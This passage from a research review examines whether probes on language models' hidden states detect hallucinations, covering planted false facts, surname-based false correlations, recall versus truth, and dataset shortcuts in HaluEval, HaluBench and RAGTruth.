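The problem is different when the hidden states contain a sign of the error that goes undetected, because a better probe can solve it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes such a case. Probes detected from the hidden states that a chain of reasoning was based on corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

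Whether the information is missing also depends on which model the probe reads, because a probe trained on a few thousand examples contains almost no facts of its own. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in each of fifteen further samples. On science questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong in this way, a probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B, which was given the same answers to read, reached 0.874, presumably because the larger model encodes more of the facts. Even adding a probe on a 3B Llama model to the original one raised the score to 0.845. Different models often make different mistakes, so one model can supply knowledge that another lacks.

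### Planted false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deliberately created errors of this kind. For each false claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of 40,000 synthetic documents supporting the claim and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with the same training, described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F as its answer.

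A linear truth probe trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions mostly classified the planted claims as true and the real facts as false. The exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods.

That doesn't establish that the sign was missing. The probe also classified the false claim as true when the prompt simply asserted it, although the prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged. Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 unplanted facts, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events, such as a golfer's decision about joining a new league.

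So for most of the planted claims, the hidden states did contain a sign, but the ordinary truth probe misread it. No linear sign was found for the most plausible claims, though an MLP probe might have found a non-linear one. It is also uncertain what the successful probes detected, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. Planting true facts as well was meant to control for such side effects.

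The effect of plausibility makes sense because a hidden state can represent a conflict between a false statement and other things the model has learned. A false report about a golfer creates very little conflict of this kind compared with a false law of gravity.

Ordinary training can also teach a model false facts. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. A model may make false statements while reasoning towards that answer, and the reward reinforces them too. Across six models, recall of such statements on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements that received no reward. Whether the model had retracted the statement made almost no difference. The models also became less likely to abstain when asked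 about these statements. The study didn't include truth probes, but it describes a common way for models to learn to recall their own errors.

### False correlations between names and facts

A model can learn a false association even if every sentence in its training text is true. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. They gave each person the attribute linked to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise chose it at random. They then trained small GPT-2-style models on profiles of 10,000 of these people, each written in 50 ways. Here the language model learns the shortcut from surname to attribute, whereas in other cases the detector learns a shortcut.

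Suppose there are 100 cities and ρ is 0.9. For a person the model has never encountered, guessing the birth city from the surname is right about 90% of the time. The exceptions are random and nothing in the name distinguishes them, so no detector can use the model's hidden states to separate the wrong guesses from the right ones.

The actual test was easier in principle. Wang and colleagues took 2,000 people from the training data, changed their middle names to create people who weren't in it, and asked the model where each person was born. The detectors had to separate the real profiles from the altered ones, and a memory of the real ones could have helped. The detectors were:

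- perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own answer
- two measures of entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens
- a score computed from attention patterns
- a linear probe on the hidden states

Some of these worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROCs fell sharply as ρ increased, and at 0.9 most no longer had reasonable precision. The same happened when the researchers taught the profiles to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model. In a variant that linked the wording of a question to a person's profession, the AUROC of perplexity fell from almost perfect to very poor.

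These results show that common detectors fail when correlations are strong, but not that the hidden states lack the information, because the only probe tested was linear. The labels also record whether a person was in the training data, not whether a given answer is right. When the correlation is strong, a model can answer from the surname even for people in its training data. Training then puts little pressure on the model to memorise facts about them, so there is little memorised information to detect.

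Wang and colleagues trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unseen people, but this didn't solve the problem. As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Larger models did no better, although the range was only 100 million to about 1 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues give some evidence about larger models. As Qwen models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but errors the model repeated every time stayed about as common or increased slightly.

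Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By this measure, "computer scientist" overlaps about eight times as much with the wrong answer as with the right one.

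For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector became less accurate as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest-overlap group. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, only confidence could be tested, and it rose with overlap. That is weaker evidence, because correct answers often share articles with the question too, and a good model should be more confident about them.

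The paper also includes a theorem about kernel regression, a simplified learner that fits all its training data and still generalises well. In a region where a simple pattern predicts 99% of the labels, the learner's confidence on new cases approaches 0.98, so a detector with a threshold below 0.98 flags almost none of them. But every answer about an unseen case is a hallucination under the theorem's definition, even though 99% of the answers in that region would be right. The theorem also covers only thresholds on the output, so it does not apply to probes on hidden states.

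### Recall and truth

An older explanation for why probes succeed is that they detect whether the model is dealing with familiar material. *HalluCana* (2024) reported that hidden states encode familiarity with the context, and that this familiarity accounts for the part of a correctness probe's performance that generalises. *FactCheckmate* (2024) found that hidden states from the question alone could predict hallucinations, which fits that explanation because the model has not yet produced an answer.

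*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. Its example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model can use that association to complete both a true sentence about where Obama studied and a false one about where he was born.

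They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata, 12,293 questions in all. For each answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average for correct answers, they called it an associated hallucination. Otherwise it was unassociated. Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then tested how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers:

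| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

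Popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did but was useless for detecting associated ones. Associated errors were also much more common for well-known people. In the top third of the popularity scale, they made up 14% of Llama's answers and about 29% of its errors. In the bottom third, they made up about 1% of both.

Refusal training had similar difficulties. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for new questions that had led to associated errors to only 33%.

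These results support the claim that recall accounts for much of what probes detect, but "not truthfulness" is too strong. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.69 requires a D of at least 0.21, so associated errors and correct answers have different hidden states. Some of that difference may be unrelated to truth. For example, errors may be more common on questions about fathers than on questions about birth dates, and the hidden state encodes which of the two is being asked about. Because of how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups, associated errors also depend more on the name than correct answers do on average, and a probe could use that difference.

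Associated errors and correct answers reportedly also overlap almost completely in measures of clustering. These measures depend on all the variation in the hidden states, and truth accounts for little of it, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that the model does not represent these errors as errors.

### Two sources of a truth signal

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which studied 12 models on four question sets, suggests that a probe detects different signals in different answers. The signal can depend on information that flows from the question to the answer (the "question-anchored" pathway) or come from the answer itself (the "answer-anchored" pathway).

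The first step was to block attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". Cases where this changed the probe's verdict were classified as question-anchored, and the rest as answer-anchored. Blocking randomly chosen words had little effect. This step alone can't establish that there are two mechanisms, because sorting cases by whether the verdict changed guarantees two groups that respond differently to the blocking.

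Replacing the subject of a correctly answered question with one from another question changed the probe's classification far more often in the question-anchored group than in the answer-anchored group. When Luo and colleagues removed the question and gave the model only its own answer, the probe's scores shifted substantially in the question-anchored group and hardly at all in the answer-anchored group. The answer-anchored signal therefore can't come from comparing the answer with the question. It may reflect, for example, that some kinds of answer are more often wrong.

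The model answered question-anchored cases correctly more often than answer-anchored ones, which tended to involve more obscure subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the probe's signal comes from the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and from patterns in the answer when it doesn't.

Part of the link with accuracy could come from how the answers were sorted. If blocking the question usually makes a probe predict "hallucinated", the verdicts that change are mostly those that were "correct" before, and most of those answers really are correct. The link with popularity could partly have the same cause, since models are more often right about popular subjects.

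A probe could predict from the unmodified hidden state which of the two groups a case belonged to, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 in three models. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, using separate probes for the two groups raised the AUROC for detecting hallucinations from 0.776 to 0.812, and adjusting the attention from answer to question raised it to 0.831. Neither method supplies knowledge that the model lacks, so a false association that the model learned as fact could still produce a strong question-anchored signal that the answer is correct.

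### Uncertainty, familiarity or truth

Sceptics argue that models make most of their errors on unfamiliar subjects, where they are also uncertain. A probe can therefore score well by detecting either familiarity or uncertainty, but it will fail when a model is familiar with a subject, confident and wrong. The results on associated errors and surnames fit this argument, as do the "stubborn" errors that GHOST targets.

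The best evidence that probes detect more than uncertainty comes from experiments that hold confidence fixed. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three models questions from FinQA, which require calculating figures from company filings. The models then answered each question eight more times. The comparison below includes only cases in which all eight new answers matched the original. Between 15 and 23% of these answers were wrong.

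| Model | Best single output signal | Linear probe before the answer | Linear probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probes clearly detect something that output probabilities and agreement between samples miss. But most of this signal is present before the model has written anything, so the probes may be detecting the difficulty of the question. For Llama, reading the answer raised the probe's score by only 0.002. In a smaller test, a probe on a model with random weights scored about 0.63 using only surface features of the text. The probes' scores also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang moved them between two sets of financial questions, which suggests that they rely partly on features specific to each set.

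Tan and colleagues also found that probes outperform confidence measures on repeated errors. With Llama-3.1-8B, an MLP probe scored 0.79 on both science and trivia questions, while a measure of disagreement between samples scored 0.46 on science and 0.52 on trivia. But errors had to be the same in every sample while correct answers could vary, so a trained probe could score slightly higher by treating unusual consistency as a sign of error.

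Neither study rules out familiarity as an explanation for its results. A model can be confident about a subject it has rarely encountered, and two questions can produce equally consistent answers even when one is much harder. To separate familiarity from truth, an experiment has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

Researchers could do this by planting facts about several hundred invented bridges. They would train a model on the same number of documents about each bridge, all stating an opening year. For half the bridges, a coin toss would decide whether the stated year counts as true, and no other document would contain evidence about it. For the other half, the documents would also give the designer's birth year. If a bridge's stated opening year of 1931 was true, the designer might have been born in 1890. If it was false, the birth year might be 1925, which would make the designer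 six years old when the bridge opened. The researchers would train the probe on some bridges and test it on others.

A probe that detects only familiarity would score about 0.5 on both halves, because the model has read about every bridge equally often. A probe that detects conflict with the model's other knowledge would score above 0.5 on the bridges with designers. No probe could score above 0.5 on the coin-toss bridges except through chance or a flaw in the experiment, so that half would be a useful check for accidental clues in the wording.

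The experiment should also include bridges that don't appear in the model's training data. Some of the model's guesses about them would be right by luck, and a probe that tracks familiarity would give these the same low scores as the wrong guesses. Comparing only answers that the model repeats every time would hold confidence fixed. Testing MLP probes at several layers would reduce the risk of concluding that the activations contain no sign of an error when the probe has simply failed to detect it.

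*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes two further controls for tests that use real questions. If a test combines easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ended, a probe can score well just by detecting recent dates. The first control adds obscure questions about older events that the model gets wrong, so that detecting recent dates is no longer enough. The second is a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, subject, length and keywords. A probe provides evidence about the model's internal information only to the extent that it outperforms this classifier.

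## Answers written for a dataset and answers the model gives itself

A probe can score well by recognising difficult questions or the way false answers are worded. The wording is a particular risk when someone wrote the false answers on purpose, as in most hallucination benchmarks, according to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026). ChatGPT wrote most of the false answers in the benchmark HaluEval on request, and *HaluEval* (2023) describes a filter that then selected the difficult ones. In free generation, by contrast, the false answers are the model's own mistakes.

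### One question in both kinds of data

One HaluEval question asks which city 750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are in. According to the supplied text, both skyscrapers are in New York City. The false answer is a thirteen-word sentence that repeats both addresses and puts them in Albany. If the true answer is just "New York City", a probe gets two training examples with the same question, and the false one is about four times as long.

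If this happens often, length alone makes a good detector. Let p be the share of hallucinated answers that are full sentences and q the share of true answers that are. A detector that flags every full sentence has

AUROC = ½ + (p − q)/2

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the AUROC is 0.9. New examples from the same dataset have the same pattern, so a held-out test doesn't reveal the problem. If we apply the detector to a model that always answers in full sentences, p and q are both 1, so the detector flags every answer and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The true and false answers may also differ in ways that are harder to notice than length, such as word choice and punctuation, because the true ones come from an existing question set and the false ones from ChatGPT.

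In free generation, the model gets the same question and might write "Both buildings are in New York City." A person or a second model compares this with the reference answer and labels it correct. The same model writes both the right and the wrong answers, so a classifier can't infer the label from differences between two writers.

When a model generates its own answers, the question alone can predict the label. Easy questions mostly produce true answers and hard ones mostly produce false answers, so a probe can do well without using the answer at all. Paired data avoids this problem because each question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one.

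Researchers could avoid both problems by asking the model each question many times and keeping only the questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Each question would then have both true and false answers from the same model. But the dataset would leave out errors the model makes every time, which are among the hardest to detect.

### PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that much of the apparent progress in hallucination detection comes from how the datasets were made. They compared 22 detection methods on six datasets using Llama-3.3-70B. They also tested 11 other models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but used only four methods and two datasets for these.

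The paper classes HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical set MedHallu and a set of legal questions as "teacher-forced", meaning that the prompt contains ready-made answers. It classes the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as live generation.

One of the 22 methods is their own probe, DRIFT. Rohan Bhatnagar and colleagues gave an unrelated detector the same name, so "layer-difference probe" is a clearer name for this one. The probe averages the answer's hidden states at each of four upper layers and computes the difference between the averages for each of the six pairs of layers. It also computes two summary numbers for each pair, then applies logistic regression to all 49,164 resulting numbers.

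As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured word overlap between the false answer and the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. This score uses nothing from the language model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. These are some of the other results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
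|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Layer-difference probe | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

SAPLMA, the layer-difference probe and activation variance all learn from answers labelled true or false. Activation variance uses the variation in hidden states across ten sampled answers. MIND, HaloScope and SelfCheckGPT don't need these labels. MIND learns from the model's uncertainty, HaloScope looks for structure in unlabelled answers, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether ten further samples contradict the answer.

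Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that high scores on the teacher-forced datasets mostly reflect the text of the answers. On live generation, label-free methods score near chance, while SAPLMA and the layer-difference probe reach about 0.91 on HaluBench and average 0.88 across the 12 models. On RAGTruth, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57.

The paper's tables contradict parts of this. On RAGTruth, activation variance scored 0.78 and a method called PRISM scored 0.39, both outside the stated range. On HaluBench, word overlap scored 0.77, although the text gives about 0.50. MIND and HaloScope scored 0.67 there, which is weak but better than chance, since guessing on 100 test answers would typically score within about 0.06 of 0.5. The layer-difference probe's score on HaluEval is 0.96 in one table, 0.91 in another and 0.64 in a third, so any single number from the paper is weak evidence.

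### What word overlap can establish

The formula for the control compares the false answer with the reference answer, so it gives only one score per pair. Both answers in a pair would then have the same score, and the AUROC would be 0.5. The reported 0.98 must come from another calculation, perhaps one that compares each answer with the reference. If so, the control already uses the correct answer to score the others, and a true answer that matches the reference gets the highest possible score.

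A probe that reads a single answer has no reference answer to compare it with. "Paris" and "Lyon" have no words in common, but that difference doesn't show which is the capital of France. High word overlap scores therefore show only that true and false answers contain different words, not that the wording of a single answer reveals its label. A better control would be a text classifier trained on single answers without the question. If it scored 0.95 on new answers, a probe with the same score would be poor evidence that the hidden states contain anything beyond information about wording.

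Hussain and Kantarcioglu also mark a method's result as an artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. But two detectors can have the same AUROC for different reasons. If HaluEval's false answers were easy to recognise, most supervised probes should have learned to recognise them, but only six of the 22 methods scored above 0.85 on HaluEval, while 15, including SAPLMA, scored 0.58 or less.

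SAPLMA's score of 0.54 is especially odd because a linear probe on quantized models scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions. The prompt may explain the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe prompts that contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer, whereas most researchers with paired data show the model one answer at a time. Their criticism of the two-answer prompt is fair, but it doesn't necessarily apply to single-answer prompts.

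Another of their experiments is much better evidence against relying on ready-made answers. When the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, the layer-difference probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Similarly, in a pilot by Lee and colleagues, a direction from paired data scored 0.477 on a model's own answers. CH-Wang and colleagues also found that probes trained on synthetic errors often did poorly on natural ones.

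Wording may explain only part of the drop. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than false answers written by ChatGPT, because the model presumably assigned them a high probability. The labels may also contain more errors, since someone has to judge each new answer. It is also unclear whether Hussain and Kantarcioglu retrained the probe on the new answers. If they didn't, 0.62 measures how well the old direction transfers, and a probe trained on the model's own answers might do much better.

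### Who wrote the answers in HaluBench

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as freely generated answers that an automated judge has labelled. The paper that introduced it gives a different account. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled it from six sources:

| Source | Examples | Origin of the hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | about 10,000 | ChatGPT, on request |
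| Finance, reading comprehension, Covid-19 and biomedical questions | about 4,000 | GPT-4o, rewriting correct answers |
| RAGTruth | 900 | natural errors by several models |

For the four sets in the middle row, GPT-4o was asked to change a correct answer subtly, so that it would be wrong but still look valid. People who checked 200 of these examples agreed with the labels 94% of the time. The sets were made carefully, but they don't test free generation, because Llama-3.3-70B and the other tested models were given these answers as input and didn't generate any of them.

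About two thirds of HaluBench therefore comes from HaluEval, one of the datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu exclude from their conclusions as contaminated. If they drew their 500 HaluBench examples at random, the AUROC of 0.91 mostly measures performance on HaluEval with one answer per prompt. That would explain why a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, the highest transfer between any two datasets in the paper. It would also fit SAPLMA's results, since the probe failed on HaluEval when the prompt contained both answers but did well on largely the same questions when it contained one.

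An overall score can also hide large differences between the source datasets. When Ravi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether answers were faithful to their source texts, it was right on 83% of the HaluEval examples, but only 55% of the finance examples and 58% of the reading-comprehension ones. A separate AUROC for each dataset would show whether the probes can detect GPT-4o's subtle changes or mainly the easier HaluEval errors.

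The learning curves also don't show whether the classifiers detect style or truth. On HaluBench, the best method did about as well with 20 training examples as with all of them. An obvious style in the hallucinated answers could explain this, but a strong truth direction could be just as easy to learn.

RAGTruth contains natural errors, but they come from six other models, so Llama-3.3-70B was again reading answers it hadn't written. The dataset probably doesn't explain the near-chance scores, because *Grounding Probes* reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth with smaller models as readers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 of RAGTruth's roughly 18,000 answers, about 400 of them for training. Fitting 49,164 weights to 400 examples risks overfitting, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller SAPLMA probe did no better.

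So we can't use either dataset to measure how well a probe detects errors in a model's own answers. In PARALLAX, only the 0.62 on HaluEval is directly relevant to this question.

### Probes trained on a model's own answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that compares 16 detectors on the same answers. Four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, wrote the answers for 17 datasets, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or a refusal. The study left out the refusals and trained the supervised detectors on 60% of the remaining answers. The table gives the range across the four models, and the middle column uses each model's average over eight question-answering datasets.

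| Detector | Question answering | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 |
| MIND | 0.75–0.78 | 0.63–0.84 |
| HaloScope | 0.57–0.61 | 0.57–0.61 |
| ICR Probe | 0.58–0.61 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 |

The four models wrote new answers to RAGTruth's prompts, and SAPLMA detected errors well above chance for every model. This is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling of 0.57. MIND also did well, even though it is trained without truth labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used their own version of MIND, which may partly explain their lower scores. HaloScope's results, however, support their scepticism.

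SAPLMA scored only 0.03 to 0.08 higher than perplexity on RAGTruth, and it scored between 0.57 and 0.67 on news summaries. It did best on tasks where the model has to call a software tool, scoring 0.86 to 0.93. ICR Probe scored well below the 0.73 to 0.84 reported in its own paper, so a detector's rank depends heavily on who runs the comparison.

None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results is below 0.5, although a detector with no signal should score below 0.5 about half the time. The benchmark probably reverses a detector's scores when its AUROC would otherwise be below 0.5, which makes the weakest detectors look slightly better than they should. This could matter for an AUROC of 0.53, but not for one of 0.78.

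In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar and colleagues report higher scores for short answers. Three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters answered trivia, web-search and multiple-choice questions from memory, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference. The detector is an MLP or a small transformer that reads one middle layer. Its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In ten of them, the detector beat HaloScope and semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers.

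HaloScope scored 0.67 to 0.87 on the same answers, much better than in the other two comparisons. Bhatnagar and colleagues used the best layer for each combination and method. If they chose it using the test questions, all the scores are somewhat too high. Two of HaloScope's scores are identical to two decimal places for Qwen and Gemma, which looks like a copying error.

A version of the detector given only the question had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.87. Adding the answer raised this by 0.01 to 0.07. Most of the detector's success on these questions therefore comes from estimating from the question whether the model is likely to answer correctly, a shortcut that free generation allows. This is useful for sending difficult questions to a stronger model before the first one answers, as Bhatnagar and colleagues propose.

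The signal did carry over to other sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B and a fixed layer, a detector trained on one dataset and tested on another usually scored between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer included. These results don't show whether a linear boundary is enough, because all the detectors were non-linear.

The difficulty of the question can explain less of a probe's score when answers are long. When a model writes several paragraphs about a court case, it mixes correct and invented details, so a single prompt supplies examples of both classes in the model's own words. On such text, perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy scored between 0.60 and 0.76, well below the linear probes of Obeso and colleagues. A probe could still score better by relying on the kind of detail, since some kinds, such as citations, are wrong more often than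 others.

The same probes were trained mainly on names, dates and similar details, but they also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.845 for the 8B Llama model and 0.864 for the 70B. This is encouraging because a wrong solution need not contain an invented name. Their advantage over other methods was less consistent. Semantic entropy scored 0.852 for the smaller model, slightly higher than the probe, and 0.793 for the larger, which was lower.

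### Training on text that another model wrote

Ready-made answers differ from a model's own answers in that someone else wrote them and their errors are often deliberate. To isolate the effect of authorship, Obeso and colleagues trained one probe on Mistral-Small-24B with text that the model had written itself and another with text from Llama-3.1-8B. Both models had answered similar prompts and made their errors naturally. The two probes' AUROCs differed by at most 0.02.

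Obeso and colleagues also tested probes on five models, applying each probe to the other models' answers. The scores were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model's own answers, so who wrote the text made little difference in this setting. This suggests that deliberate errors are the bigger problem with ready-made data, although the experiment didn't include any for comparison. All five probes did better on text from smaller models than from larger ones. The researchers suggest that text from a larger model may contain facts that the model reading it hasn't learned.

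Research on other kinds of monitoring also suggests that the effect of synthetic text depends on what the probe should detect. Checkervarty reports that Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that the method of generating the training text mattered much more for some behaviours than for others, and most for those defined by the intent of a response rather than its surface form. The truth of an answer isn't defined by its surface form, but it isn't quite defined by intent either, so the finding applies to hallucinations only by analogy.

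Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction, using conversations written by four other models. Detecting instruction-following is the closest of these tasks to hallucination detection, because some of its negative examples contradict a supplied source or embellish a text.

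Probes for instruction-following in Gemma-3-27B averaged 0.71 after training on 590 synthetic conversations, written by models that received only a definition and one example. Probes of the same design scored 0.98 when Checkervarty trained them on examples from the test datasets. The hidden states therefore contained the information, and the probe could represent the right boundary, but training on the synthetic conversations did not find it.

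A more detailed description of the test conversations helped, but the probes still needed many examples. Cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered the AUROC for instruction-following by up to 0.21, compared with a few hundredths for the other two tasks. This was mostly because the instruction task covers several kinds of failure, and examples of one kind helped the probe little in detecting the others. For example, training on unjustified refusals doesn't help a probe detect replies that contradict a document.

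Checkervarty measured this by training probes on one kind of conversation and testing them on the other kinds, separately for generated examples and for examples from the real datasets:

| Task | Generated examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction-following | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The scores are higher on generated examples in every row. This may be because a language model writes its "bad" replies in a similar style whatever the kind of failure, and a probe can detect that style. A researcher who tested only on generated conversations would greatly overestimate how well a probe generalises on real ones.

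## Shortcuts in the training labels

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is meant to capture. One example is a style that recurs in the "bad" replies a language model has made up. An ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal the shortcut, because the test examples usually come from the same source as the training data. A larger test set from that source only estimates the same inflated score more precisely.

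### One task out of three

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collects six language models' responses to 2,965 prompts. The prompts cover three tasks: 989 ask the model to answer an everyday question from three retrieved passages, 943 ask it to summarise a news article, and 1,033 data-to-text prompts ask it to describe a business, such as a restaurant, from its Yelp listing. Only the data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format that lists field names and values between brackets.

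Hallucinations are much more common in the data-to-text answers. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of these answers contain one, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. Niu and colleagues attribute many of these errors to inconsistent handling of JSON. A labelling rule also contributes, because an answer counts as hallucinated if it says there is no WiFi when the listing leaves the WiFi field empty.

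Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, measured how well a detector can do from this difference alone. Their rule flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else, so it doesn't need to read the answer at all. They compared it with published scores for Llama 2 7B:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
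| Flag every data-to-text answer | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, scoring tokens | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, scoring chunks of text | 0.746 |

The semantic entropy probe estimates semantic entropy from the hidden states. ReDeEP combines measures of how much the model attends to the source and how much its small networks add from stored knowledge. For Llama 2 13B, the rule scored even higher, at 0.809, while the four other scores ranged from 0.803 to 0.824.

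The rule's score follows from counting pairs. The paper's results imply a test set of 150 answers per task, of which 123 data-to-text answers, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries are hallucinated. A tie between two answers counts as half:

| Hallucinated answer from | True answer from | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | Other tasks | 47.9% | 100% |
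| Data-to-text | Data-to-text | 6.6% | 50% |
| Other tasks | Other tasks | 40.1% | 50% |
| Other tasks | Data-to-text | 5.5% | 0% |

The total is 0.479 + 0.033 + 0.200, or 0.712. Almost half the pairs compare a hallucinated data-to-text answer with a true answer from another task, and any detector that recognises the task gets all of these right.

Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama 2 7B to detect the JSON task, and it had an AUROC of 1.0. This makes the shortcut available to any probe, but it doesn't establish that a particular detector uses it. ReDeEP's scores are better evidence of that. Its AUROC was 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text, compared with 0.73 on all three together. A pooled AUROC can be higher than the score on every single task only if the detector correctly ranks many pairs of responses from different tasks.

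A plain logistic regression on the hidden state of the last token had an AUROC of 0.795 on the pooled data, higher than any detector in the first table. Within tasks, its AUROC was 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on data-to-text and 0.64 on summaries. Using the table of pairs, a detector that ranks every data-to-text answer above all the others and has an AUROC of 0.65 within each of the two groups would have a pooled AUROC of 0.479 + 0.467 × 0.65, or about 0.78. A detector can therefore score about as well as the probe if it identifies the task perfectly and is only modestly able to detect hallucinations within each task.

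Some within-task results are much better. SAPLMA scored 0.89 on questions that Mistral 7B had answered, and logistic regression scored 0.875 on questions that Llama 3 8B had answered. These results are uncertain because they come from small test sets and the best layer, but they suggest that probes may detect more than the task.

Dubanowska and colleagues also tested the probe on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama 2 7B answered the questions, and Llama 3 70B labeled the answers. The probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.514, while one trained on SQuAD scored 0.686. They conclude that such detectors perform close to random outside their training data.

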